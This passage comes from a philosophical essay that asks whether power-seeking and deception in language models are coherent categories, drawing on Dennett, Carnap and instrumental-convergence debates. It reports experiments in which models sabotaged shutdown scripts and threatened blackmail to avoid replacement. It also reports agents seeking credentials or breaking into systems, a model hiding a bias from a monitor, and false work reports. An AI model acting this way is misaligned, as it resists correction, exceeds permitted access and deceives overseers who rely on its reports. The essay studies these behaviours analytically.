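A preference for more choices can conflict with survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans: take the safe option in one of the ten rounds, or never take it. Ten of the eleven begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably risk its life in the first round. If power means having more choices, this would count as seeking power. Avoiding shutdown and keeping options open are therefore different behaviours, although they often go together.

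Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems show too little to support fears of catastrophe. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it, or pursue some power without seeking to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The theorems are equally compatible with an agent that seeks power to save whales.

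Thorstad also shows that the theorems depend on how we count outcomes. We can replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and we treat each like an end state in the earlier example, the best of the 100 outcomes has a 97/100 chance of being there. By the same reasoning, the agent should rush to enter Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between these states, but that reply no longer relies on counting outcomes.

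A defender of the theorems could answer that the rewards in Dreamland aren't independent. An agent that wants cheap flights doesn't care which sheep it counts, so all 97 states give it the same reward, and the probability that the best outcome lies outside Dreamland returns to 3/4. This answer is plausible, but it adds the assumption that goals distinguish more finely between outcomes in which the agent is active than between outcomes in which it isn't. Many goals do, but the mathematics doesn't establish this assumption.

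Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. There are 24 ways to rank these four options, and 18 of them put a crime first. But a person who helps her didn't necessarily come close to being a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random. Training doesn't assign them at random either. The objection is convincing for language models, which learn from human writing and then from examples of good conduct, though it doesn't show that such training always succeeds.

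Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), with a partial defence. Tarsney uses decision trees and allows any ranking of final outcomes, so the argument doesn't need Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that knowing this may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, an agent choosing between a large budget and a government minister's trust may get more power from the budget if it wants to build a telescope, but more from the minister's trust if it wants to change a law.

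The ranking is clearer when one option would give the agent absolute power. If an option would let the agent bring about any outcome, no other option could serve its goal better, whatever the goal was. So Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to better predict the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Power-seeking may therefore be least projectible in the situations that developers can test safely.

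### What models have done in experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. The models worked through maths problems and were warned that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown script. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, altered the script and carried on.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined the same set-up and noticed that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown, and that the prompt didn't make clear which mattered more. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Much of the effect seems to have come from ambiguous instructions. In a later paper, Palisade reported that several newer models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even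 when the instructions explicitly forbade it, and that the rate depended heavily on the instruction's wording and position. Ambiguity may not explain every case, but a general determination to survive should be less sensitive to wording and position.

In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. By varying the scenarios, Anthropic found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, so the rates of harmful behaviour are weak evidence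 of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke into an outside company seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

A single process can produce several power-seeking behaviours even when one becomes rarer as another becomes more common, because an agent that plans will often swap one route to power for another. If it can't persuade a manager, for example, it may look for a password instead. GPT-6 Astra's searches for credentials rose while most of its other misbehaviour fell, which might mean that gaining access is separate from the other behaviours, or that the model switched routes. A developer could test for switching by blocking one route and seeing whether the agent turns to another.

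### Similar pressures and shared descent

Several processes could lead a model to avoid shutdown, and they would produce different behavior in other situations. The table gives a rough prediction for each process.

| Why the model avoids shutdown | If another system will finish the task | If the task is already complete | If the prompt says shutdown takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans to finish the task | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | May still resist |
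| It misunderstands which instruction matters more | Probably accepts | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown |
| It has a habit of removing obstacles | May still resist | Probably accepts | May still resist |
| It imitates stories about machines that fear being switched off | May still resist | May still resist | May still resist |
| It values continuing to run | Resists | Resists | May still resist |

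A habit can also persist after the incentive that produced it is gone. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and it collected them and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Acquiring this resource had been a means to a reward during training, but the agent later acquired it even when doing so got in the way. A theory about what is useful for opening chests would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

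Whether a shared incentive makes these cases one kind depends on what we want to learn from them. Griffiths distinguishes homologous traits, which share an ancestor, from analogous ones, which don't. The wings of bats and birds are analogous. Anyone who understands flight can predict that both will have a large surface to push against the air, but studying a bird's feathers won't reveal that a bat's wing is skin stretched between long fingers.

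Turner and colleagues compare their work to the study of convergent evolution, in which features such as flight evolve independently. If instrumental convergence makes AI systems seek power, then power-seeking in unrelated systems is like flight in unrelated animals. Findings that follow from the incentive should carry over from one system to another, for instance that an agent will seek less power when power is less useful for its goal. Findings about the parts of a network that produce the behaviour, and remedies that target those parts, may not carry over. This is the jade problem again, but here the shared incentive gives a reason to expect some similarities.

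Two chatbots built from the same pretrained network are closer to a case of homology. If both learned from the same stories to imitate machines that resist shutdown, a method that removes the habit from one has a good chance of working on the other. The same method might have no effect on an agent that disables shutdown scripts because it has calculated that it needs more time.

An incentive also has no effect unless something responds to it. A planning process can respond by working out that a password would help, and training can respond by strengthening whatever led to reward. On Boyd's theory, a shared pressure can help unify a kind only if it produces a cluster of properties. There is no reason to expect that cluster in a system that neither plans nor learned in an environment where power led to reward.

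### Representations of power

Researchers have found representations related to power inside language models, but apparently not one that covers power-seeking as a whole. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues tried to read and control concepts, including power-seeking, through models' activations. Nina Rimsky and colleagues found a direction that changed how Llama 2 answered questions about its own survival.

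Such a direction might represent power as a topic, or a way of talking about oneself, without affecting the decision to use a password. A better test would start with an agent that disables a shutdown script when this helps with its task. Researchers would find the direction that separates these runs from ones in which it allows the shutdown, then remove it and check whether the agent also stops gaining unauthorised access and acquiring resources. They would also need comparison tasks with no power at stake, because removing the direction might stop these behaviours only by making the agent worse at planning.

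### How power-seeking does on the four tests

The behaviours on the list have little in common by definition beyond increasing or preserving what an agent can do. If an agent seeks power as a means, the behaviours should also all become more common when power is more useful and stop when the agent has achieved its goal, and the agent should switch to another when one is blocked. Experiments so far haven't shown this cluster of properties. An agent that valued power for itself would lack part of the cluster, since it would keep seeking power after completing its task.

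There is also little evidence that findings about one power-seeking behavior apply to others. Results from the shutdown experiments vary even with the wording of the prompt, so they are a poor basis for predicting whether a model will look for passwords. It is more plausible that findings generalize in planning agents, because the same process could produce every behavior on the list.

That process would be a common cause, but it also produces plans that have nothing to do with power. The category that supports predictions might then be pursuing a goal without regard for what the user has permitted, which is close to OpenAI's account of overeagerness. A developer could compare this category with power-seeking by giving agents a forbidden shortcut that saves time but gives them no additional power. If the agents that take the shortcut are also the ones that disable shutdown scripts, overeagerness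 is the better predictor.

What counts as power-seeking depends heavily on the interests of the person classifying it. A mathematician studying options may count leaving a vase intact as power-seeking, while someone worried about catastrophe will exclude it and ask whether the designers intended the agent to gain power. They can agree on everything the agent did and still classify it differently.

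Power-seeking as a whole is therefore a poor candidate for a natural kind on Boyd's theory. The planned pursuit of power as a means to another goal is a better candidate, at least within a single agent. Across different agents, it may be a functional kind that supports predictions about incentives. A developer who finds that her model no longer resists shutdown still has to test whether it steals passwords.

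## Categories that predict behaviour without a matching mechanism

Nobody has found a single mechanism that produces all deception in language models, or one for all sycophancy or all power-seeking. A defender of these categories can reply that a category doesn't need a single mechanism as long as it helps people predict what models will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended beliefs and desires in this way, while many philosophers thought they must either match structures in the brain or not exist.

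Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the physical stance and calculate the current in every circuit. She could take the design stance, assume that the computer runs its program correctly, and work out what the program does. Or she could take the intentional stance, assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett sometimes takes the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, according to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*.

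### Measuring a pattern

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, even if nobody ever finds that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. If the picture shows black and white bars with some stray dots, describing the bars and listing the stray dots may take far fewer bits.

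The same test works for a category that predicts behaviour. Suppose a coding assistant has written 1,000 reports, half of them false. A developer who can't predict which are false needs 1,000 bits to record them. If she has a rule that predicts them from the circumstances, such as "it misleads users when a tool is missing", she needs to record only the rule and the cases where it fails. If the rule fails in a proportion p of cases, and the failures follow no pattern, each case costs

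H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With 5 per cent errors this is 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286, so the 1,000 reports take about 286 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule. With 25 per cent errors the reports take about 811 bits, plus the rule. The more accurate rule therefore reduces the total if she can state it in fewer than 714 bits, and the less accurate one does if she can state it in fewer than 189.

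A crude rule can still be the better choice. Suppose the rule with 25 per cent errors takes 50 bits to state and the one with 5 per cent takes 600. Including the bits needed to correct the errors, the totals for 1,000 reports are 861 and 886. For 2,000 reports they are 1,673 and 1,173, so the complicated rule is better only with more data. Dennett makes a similar point with two gamblers. Jones bets on a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown bets on a complicated one with few. Both get rich, and Jones may even do better because he can place more bets, so neither pattern is an illusion.

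A rule's error rate is a poor guide to its usefulness when the behaviour is rare. If only ten of the 1,000 reports are false, the developer needs about 81 bits to record which ones they are without a rule. Listing the errors of a rule that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would take 286 bits, which is worse than having no rule. But if all 50 errors are false alarms, the rule flags 60 reports, including the ten false ones, and she needs only about 39 bits to record which of those 60 are false.

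### Gliders

Dennett's main example of a real pattern comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Everything that happens on the grid follows from this rule.

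In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who recognises one can predict that it will be ten cells further along after 40 steps, if nothing gets in its way. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, listing the state of every cell takes 10,000 bits, while giving one glider's position, direction and current shape takes about 18. Yet the game's rules don't mention gliders, and no cell ever moves. Runestone Academy's *Realism* considers the objection that gliders aren't real because they consist of different cells from one moment to the next, and points out that people also replace their cells.

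One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar patterns. Someone who knew that the configuration was playing chess could work out its most likely move in her head. Without that knowledge, she would have to follow trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

Jerry Fodor, who defended the special sciences, thinks beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match the pattern people see in behaviour. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce a pattern that no single one contains. In another set of pictures, his program scattered dots more densely around five positions. It then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots and gave all three the colour that most of them had. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, though no step in the program drew an edge.

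### Four ways a network could realise a mental state

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, raise the same issue for language models. Calling a model strategically deceptive attributes beliefs and aims to it, whereas researchers who study its internals describe algorithms. Angelou and Smith argue that nobody knows how the two descriptions are related, and they set out four possibilities:

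- One internal variable matches the mental state. Their example is the refusal direction, though later experiments have complicated that case.
- The state breaks down into simpler states that have their own matches. Strategic deception might require a model of the world, of itself and of the user, as well as a long-term goal and some way to hide its reasoning.
- The network realises the state redundantly, which is multiple realisation inside a single model. It might store a fact in three slightly different ways and use whichever suits the wording of a question.
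- The state is present only in the working of the whole, which they call tacit representation.

Chess programs show how a state could be tacit. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that the piece behind it can attack. Smith and colleagues point out that a program may play many discovered attacks because it searches through possible moves and picks the best. An opponent who notices the pattern can prepare for it. But the program needn't have a component for discovered attacks, because the search can find each one independently.

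If deception is tacit in this way, looking for its counterpart inside a model may be what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and asks where the university is. The university is the way these places are organised, so there is no further building to find.

### Replies to the argument

One commenter on the post thought that "category mistake" was too strong, because a chess program must have some process for recognising a good move, even if nobody can describe it simply. At worst, the commenter argued, that process is the whole network, and finding that it occupied only half of the network would be progress. One of the authors replied that the mistake is expecting a simple description. The two disagree little, since both accept that there may be no small part to find.

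The commenter also suggested detecting lies instead of strategic deception:

1. When a model believes a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, one internal variable matches the belief.
2. Researchers can therefore build a detector for cases where a model believes one thing and states the opposite.
3. Strategic deception always involves this sort of lying.
4. A model that never sets off the detector is therefore not strategically deceptive.

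One author doubted the first step because what holds for Paris may not hold for a belief such as "this safeguard is adequate". The third step is also doubtful because people can mislead others without knowing or caring whether what they say is true, or by saying something true, as Mary does in her answer about Valentino. The detector might still catch many lies, but a model that never set it off could be deceiving people in other ways.

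Another commenter expected partial solutions to have great practical value. One author conceded in reply that it may have been overconfident to predict that even many more interpretability results wouldn't produce a reliable detector. A probe trained on labelled examples might work without any theory of how beliefs relate to algorithms. But someone has to label the examples, and calling a statement a lie already attributes a belief to the model.

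This concession matters because a probe adds up readings from a whole layer, so it can detect a state that no single part matches. But the state must leave a regular trace. Smith and colleagues compare probes to interrogators, who can exploit the stress that liars tend to feel, although a person can lie without feeling it. They also imagine a model that is only a giant table of stored answers. Its lies would leave no common trace, so no probe could generalise from some of them to the rest.

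### Real or only useful?

Dennett declines to say whether his view is a form of realism. He does distinguish the intentional stance from astrology, on the grounds that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them. A bet has to be made before the event, so people can't adjust their explanation afterwards to fit it. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, he also holds that some predictions are available only from the higher stances, so anyone who never takes them misses something real.

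Critics think that the intentional stance misleads people about language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality people attribute to them. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that most people wrongly assume that models have mental states, and that training data make the error worse by leading models to claim such states. Dennett's defenders can agree that the models' claims prove little, because their defence of the stance rests on how well it predicts behaviour. But some of its predictions fail. A user who takes a chatbot's apology as a sign of regret may expect it to avoid the mistake next time, but the apology is no grounds for expecting this if the chatbot keeps no record of the conversation. Saying that the same chatbot "wants to finish the task" might still predict its behaviour well, so people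 have to test each attribution separately.

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. They find this harder to apply to language models than to animals. An observer can assume that a hungry dog wants food and infer from its actions where it believes the food is. With a language model, the observer may know neither what it wants nor what it believes, and its apparent beliefs can change with the prompt. If it only converses, she also can't check its words against its actions.

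Two descriptions can also be equally accurate on average but disagree about the case that matters most. Dennett imagines two people who have each predicted a woman's behaviour successfully, but only one of whom predicts her suicide. Because each has been right at times when the other was wrong, he thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them had identified her real beliefs. By Dennett's test, which counts every error equally, a description that correctly predicts 99 per cent of an agent's actions describes a real pattern. But if it doesn't predict that the agent will disable a shutdown script, it fails on the action a safety tester most needs to predict.

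### New situations

Knowing the mechanism behind a pattern helps to predict when the pattern will break down. In the Game of Life, debris can destroy a glider, and anyone can work out whether it will by applying the rule to the cells. A chess program that looks six moves ahead may seem to avoid every trap until it faces one that takes eight moves to close. Someone who knew only that the program avoided traps would not expect it to fail there.

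Smith and colleagues discuss a case in which correctly predicting a model's behaviour in familiar situations may reveal little about the mechanism behind it. The model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been planning to hide its reasons, or only have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

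Both descriptions predict the same summaries, so compressing the training data can't show which is right. A researcher could tell the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries any more. If the model then began to mention nationality openly, that would support the view that it had been hiding its reasons. If it kept to the harsher wording, habit would be the better explanation, though the model might not have believed the researcher.

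### Detection and intervention

Developers want to detect deception from a model's internals mainly because a strategic deceiver could behave well whenever someone was watching. A category that predicts behaviour only from past behaviour can't solve this problem. How well a probe or an intervention could work depends on how the network implements deception.

| How the network realises deception | What a probe could detect | What removing the relevant parts could do |
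|---|---|---|
| One variable matches it | Deception itself | Stop it, unless other parts compensate |
| It breaks down into simpler states | The simpler states, some of which honest tasks also need | Stop it, but perhaps damage other abilities |
| Several parts realise it redundantly | All cases only if the training examples cover every part | Stop it only if researchers find every part |
| Only the whole realises it | A regular side effect, if there is one | Little, without damaging the whole model |

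Even a tacit state can give people a way to change behaviour. Dennett's example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which should draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more reliably than changing the sign's colour, so we should explain its effect at the level of beliefs. Similarly, a developer might reduce an assistant's false reports by telling it that someone will compare them with the log. She wouldn't need to know how the network represents this information, but she would need to check that the assistant hadn't started to misreport work that the log doesn't cover.

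Training can also change a pattern of behaviour that has no matching mechanism. A programmer who wanted a chess program to stop playing discovered attacks would have no component to delete, but could subtract points for those moves when the program compares its options. Developers therefore can't remove such a pattern by deleting one part, but they may still be able to change it through what they tell the model or what they reward in training.

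### Would other learners find the same categories?

A pattern can be real even if not every observer would notice it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed, is the stronger claim that the world's structure will lead many different learners to approximately the same high-level categories. If that is true of deception, a capable model should learn the category even if nobody teaches it the word.

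Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a container. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles summarise nearly everything that could help a human or an alien predict its behaviour. He makes the idea precise with natural latents, which are hidden quantities that meet two conditions. Any one part of the system is enough to estimate the quantity, and once someone knows the quantity, the parts provide almost no further information about one another. For example, if a coin is biased to land heads 70 per cent of the time, any batch of 1,000 flips will usually show this to within about three percentage points. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing from one batch about the next.

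By analogy, a model's honesty would be a natural latent if its coding reports and its contract summaries each revealed the same level of honesty. Once we knew that level, the model's record on code would not help us predict its behaviour with contracts any better. GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results are some evidence against a single level of honesty.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely dealing with concepts such as friendship or loyalty. A commenter proposed honesty as a test case and doubted that it would pass. Ant traps fool ants into carrying poison home as food, but we wouldn't call the person who sets one dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might regard humans the way we regard ants. Another commenter distinguished an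 ambush in war from luring enemies with a white flag, since both sides benefit if surrender remains a trusted signal.

These examples suggest that what counts as honest depends on relationships and values that another learner might not share. Misleading others is a better candidate for a natural abstraction, because it includes traps, ambushes and false surrenders without requiring anyone to judge whether they were morally wrong.

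In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared model of reality. Critics answer that people chose what to photograph and write about, so the networks may be converging on a human view of the world. Two language models could agree about deception because both learned from people who already classified certain actions as deceptive. A defender can reply that with sufficiently varied data, these choices would not matter. Critics respond that more human data would cover more of the world, but people would still have selected it.

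Learners that have never seen human data would provide better evidence. For example, McCracken and colleagues found the same abstract method in small networks trained only on modular addition. But each sum has one right answer, whereas learners with different goals may have reason to classify deceptive acts differently.

Researchers could train agents from scratch in a simulated world where they trade and compete, with no human language. They could then look for an internal category that covers false signals, hidden goods and faked retreats. To compare it with a language model's category, they would show the agents new episodes, give the language model written descriptions of them, and check whether probes on the two systems sorted the episodes alike. If the world's structure explains convergence, the systems should agree even about borderline cases, but if human data explains it, they should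 agree much less than two language models do. The agents and the language model should also have different architectures, because similar networks may learn similar solutions whatever data they are trained on.

A cheaper experiment would remove words such as "lie" and "deceive", and discussions of which acts count as deception, from one model's pretraining text but keep descriptions of the acts themselves. If the model still grouped the acts together, the grouping wouldn't depend on people's labels, though it might still depend on which acts people chose to describe.

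Convergence that comes from human data can still be useful to a developer whose models learn mostly from human writing, but she has less reason to expect familiar categories in a model that learns mainly by trial and error in simulated tasks.

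## Whether to keep, split or replace safety terms

A developer who finds that "deception" covers different kinds of processes has to decide what to do about the word. Machery wanted psychologists to drop "concept" for a similar reason, but other options are less drastic. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) lists four options for a defective concept: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. Conceptual engineering is the work of assessing concepts, proposing better ones and getting people to adopt them.

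### Better concepts and changed subjects

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed the best-known method for replacing a concept, which he called explication. One of his examples was "fish". The everyday concept suits fishmongers, but biologists needed one that excluded whales. As Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree:

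- Similarity: it can do the old concept's job in most of the relevant contexts.
- Exactness: it has more explicit rules for use.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many generalisations.
- Simplicity: its rules and the generalisations about it are simple. This mainly helps to choose between candidates that do well on the other three.

Fruitfulness is close to projectibility. Biologists who exclude whales from the fish category can generalise about how fish breathe without making an exception for animals with lungs. But a concept can be fruitful for one purpose and not for another, so Carnap thought no replacement was the only correct one.

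The philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what a concept is for before asking how to improve it. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (2020), she distinguishes two kinds of improvement. People can learn more about what a concept already covers, as when they discover that poverty takes different forms in old and young people. Or they can change what it covers, as legislators did when they extended marriage to same-sex couples. Discovering that models mislead by omission is an improvement of the first kind. Restricting the term "deception" to planned cases would be a change of the second kind, and would need a purpose to justify it.

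P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, finds a more careful argument behind this comparison, which is that people use everyday concepts in kitchens and law courts for purposes that scientific concepts don't serve. For example, a definition of temperature won't settle whether a bath is really warm when it feels warm to one person and cold to another.

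Cappelen replies that people can use a sentence with slightly different meanings and still be talking about the same thing. When astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto, they didn't stop talking about planets. This reply is convincing for small changes, but whether people are still talking about the same thing depends on which cases the new definition leaves out. If a user asks whether a chatbot deceived her by leaving something out, a developer who answers with a score that counts only false statements has changed the subject.

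Cappelen also doubts that people have much control over what words mean. A company can decide what its own test counts as "deceptive", but not what newspaper readers understand by the word. If it narrows the definition and keeps the word, a good score may mislead the public.

### The botanist who studied red things

*Red-Thing-Ism* (Bostock, 2025) imagines a botanist who goes to the Amazon to study red things. She sees hummingbirds at red flowers and parrots at red fruit, and suspects that red attracts birds. Then she finds bushes whose leaves are red underneath, where the colour reflects light back into the leaf. In the end she can say little except which pigments tend to make things red. Her category groups fruit with leaves, though they have nothing important in common here, and separates red flowers from flowers of other colours that do the same job.

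Bostock thinks that AI safety researchers often make this mistake, and that most people who talk about deception lump together three things:

- producing text that doesn't represent the AI's best model of the world
- treating a person as someone with beliefs, and trying to move those beliefs away from the AI's own best guess
- treating a person as a set of behaviours and triggering one of them, much as people feed ants borax mixed with sugar

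The first two are close to lying and to attempted strategic deception. The third needn't involve anyone's beliefs, so a search for hidden beliefs would miss it.

Donald Hobson, a commenter, defended categories that group things with different origins. Trees evolved in many plant lineages, but "tree" is still a useful category because plants that fill the same role can be alike in many ways. This repeats the argument for functional kinds, which works where a shared pressure produces shared properties.

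The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger replied that concepts such as scheming and stealth, defined as a model's "ability to reason about and circumvent oversight", make sense for AI systems of roughly human ability, because there is a fact about how well a human overseer would have understood the situation if the AI hadn't interfered. If an AI could make people believe almost anything, there would be no such default to compare with, so what counted as interference would depend on people's values. Roger agreed that the term "deception" may be unclear enough for researchers to avoid.

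Bostock answered that a category like "red things" can be useful for a narrow purpose, such as arranging flowers, without being a sound basis for further research. Roger replied that researchers in serious programmes mostly know and state the assumptions their work depends on. The two positions are compatible. As long as people would still understand an AI's actions by default, a developer can use findings about scheming, but she shouldn't assume that they will hold for much more capable systems.

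Another commenter thought that science can still progress despite many studies of red things if researchers publish their raw observations. In AI safety, this would mean publishing transcripts as well as deception scores, so that others could sort the cases differently.

### Terms that include disapproval

Bostock also complains that "I don't like it" is part of what defines the third process. A phone alert that gets someone to take her medicine and an advert that gets her to buy useless pills may both work by triggering a habit. The difference between them is partly that people approve only of the alert.

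People can create a category because they disapprove of something without making disapproval a condition for belonging to it. They have the category "poison" because they don't want to be poisoned, but arsenic would damage cells whatever anyone wanted. "Weed" does depend on what people want, since a gardener who comes to like dandelions has fewer weeds even though no plant has changed. "Causing a false belief" is like "poison" because it doesn't depend on whether anyone disapproves. "Deception" becomes more like "weed" if people exclude surprise parties and white lies because they don't mind them.

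A category like "weed" is unlikely to match a process that doesn't depend on people's attitudes. But language models learn from text full of praise and blame, so they may represent those attitudes too. Suppose that one entry of an activation is 1 when a message would cause a false belief, and another is 1 when people would disapprove of the message. Otherwise both are 0. Four messages would then sit at:

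- (1, 1) for a fraudulent invoice
- (1, 0) for a story that hides a surprise party
- (0, 1) for an insult
- (0, 0) for a weather report

A probe that adds the entries for deception and disapproval scores the invoice 2, the party story and the insult 1 each, and the weather report 0. If it flags everything above 1.5, it flags only the invoice, which is the one example of deception that people disapprove of, even though the model has no single representation of that category.

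A term that includes disapproval can match something a model computes, but that computation reflects the attitudes in the model's training data. If people changed their minds about white lies, an existing probe would still apply the old boundary. Some models seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which makes it plausible that they also separate facts from attitudes in cases of deception, but the experiments on harmfulness and refusal didn't test this.

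### Three ways to count the same reports

Suppose a company's coding assistant sends 100 false reports in a month, and investigators can trace each one to its cause. Sixty come from a habit of copying typical report endings, 30 from reasoning that an honest report would earn a lower grade, and 10 from random sampling.

If the company keeps "deception" as a label for outcomes, it counts all 100 misleading reports. This suits customers, who were misled whatever the cause. Now suppose that retraining cuts the reports caused by habit from 60 to 5, while those caused by reasoning about grades rise from 30 to 40 and those caused by sampling stay at 10. The total falls from 100 to 55, so the assistant looks more honest, although planned deception has risen by a third.

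Splitting the category by mechanism would reveal this rise and suggest separate remedies. The company could change the example endings to correct the habit, have graders read the log, and adjust the sampling. But the false reports may look identical, and investigators can seldom trace a report to its cause, so most real cases would go into a fourth group, "unknown". The company could also use the split as an excuse, by telling a customer that the false report she received came from a habit and was not deception.

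A third option is to use a narrower technical term. "Log contradiction" could mean a statement in the final message that is false according to the log. This term does well on three of Carnap's criteria because it covers most of what people call deception in coding reports, two people who check the same log should usually agree, and the rule is simple. Its fruitfulness, the fourth criterion, is unknown until someone shows that it predicts something else, such as false summaries of contracts. The term also excludes statements that are true but misleading. If an assistant runs only one of fifty tests and that test passes, it can write "every test I ran passed" without contradicting the log. Training against log contradictions might encourage such statements.

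### New words for what models represent

These three options all use categories that people thought of. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models divide up the world differently, so researchers should coin words for models' categories. For example, researchers found a unit in a network that responded roughly to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to assume that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. To avoid a similar assumption about deception, a researcher who uses deceptive prompts to find a direction in a model's activations could give it a new name until she knows what it tracks.

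Hewitt and colleagues also teach new words to models. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers add a word, use it in prompts, and adjust only its embedding until the prompts tend to produce the responses they want. Since the rest of the model stays the same, it behaves as before when nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Asked for the opposite of a good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. The difference in average scores is modest, but the researchers did learn something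 about Gemma's standards from the word.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trained new words for seven concepts in a newer Gemma model. It measured how much of the gap between the model's normal replies and the training examples each word closed. The words for flattery and for wrong answers each closed 103 per cent of the gap, and the word for refusal closed 95 per cent.

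Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what its new words meant. It offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people don't use it to mean "brief".

One test put longer descriptions into prompts in place of the new word. The description for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, which works out at about 9.3 on a ten-point scale of wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training examples. But the description included instructions to give random words, cut answers short or refuse to engage. A random string of characters and a deliberately incorrect answer are wrong in different ways, so a description can reproduce a word's score without capturing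 its meaning.

The fact that a trained word works isn't evidence that it names a natural kind. Hewitt and colleagues trained an effective word for answers that bring in islands, and nobody thinks such answers form a natural kind. None of the seven concepts they trained words for was deception. To test deception, researchers could train a word on false coding reports that nobody requested, then use it in requests for contract summaries. If the summaries became misleading too, that would suggest the model groups the two behaviours. Researchers could train a second word on honest mistakes about code to check whether the first meant anything more than "false".

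The table compares all four options for "deception".

| Option | Research | Monitoring | Law | Public communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as an outcome label | Cases are easier to label, but findings may not carry over | Counts all known cases, but can hide a change in their causes | Shows who was misled | Familiar, but people may assume intent |
| Split it by mechanism | Helps to test causes and remedies | Needs evidence that is seldom available in time | May help to show what a developer could have prevented, but can also supply excuses | Precise, but hard to follow |
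| Use a narrower technical term | Easy for others to repeat | Cheap to automate, but misses some cases | May leave out harms that a court has to consider | Clear under its own name, misleading if people still call it deception |
| Coin a word for the model's category | May reveal groupings that people hadn't noticed | Untested for deception | Little use until someone can explain it | Little use until someone can explain it |

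### Choosing by use

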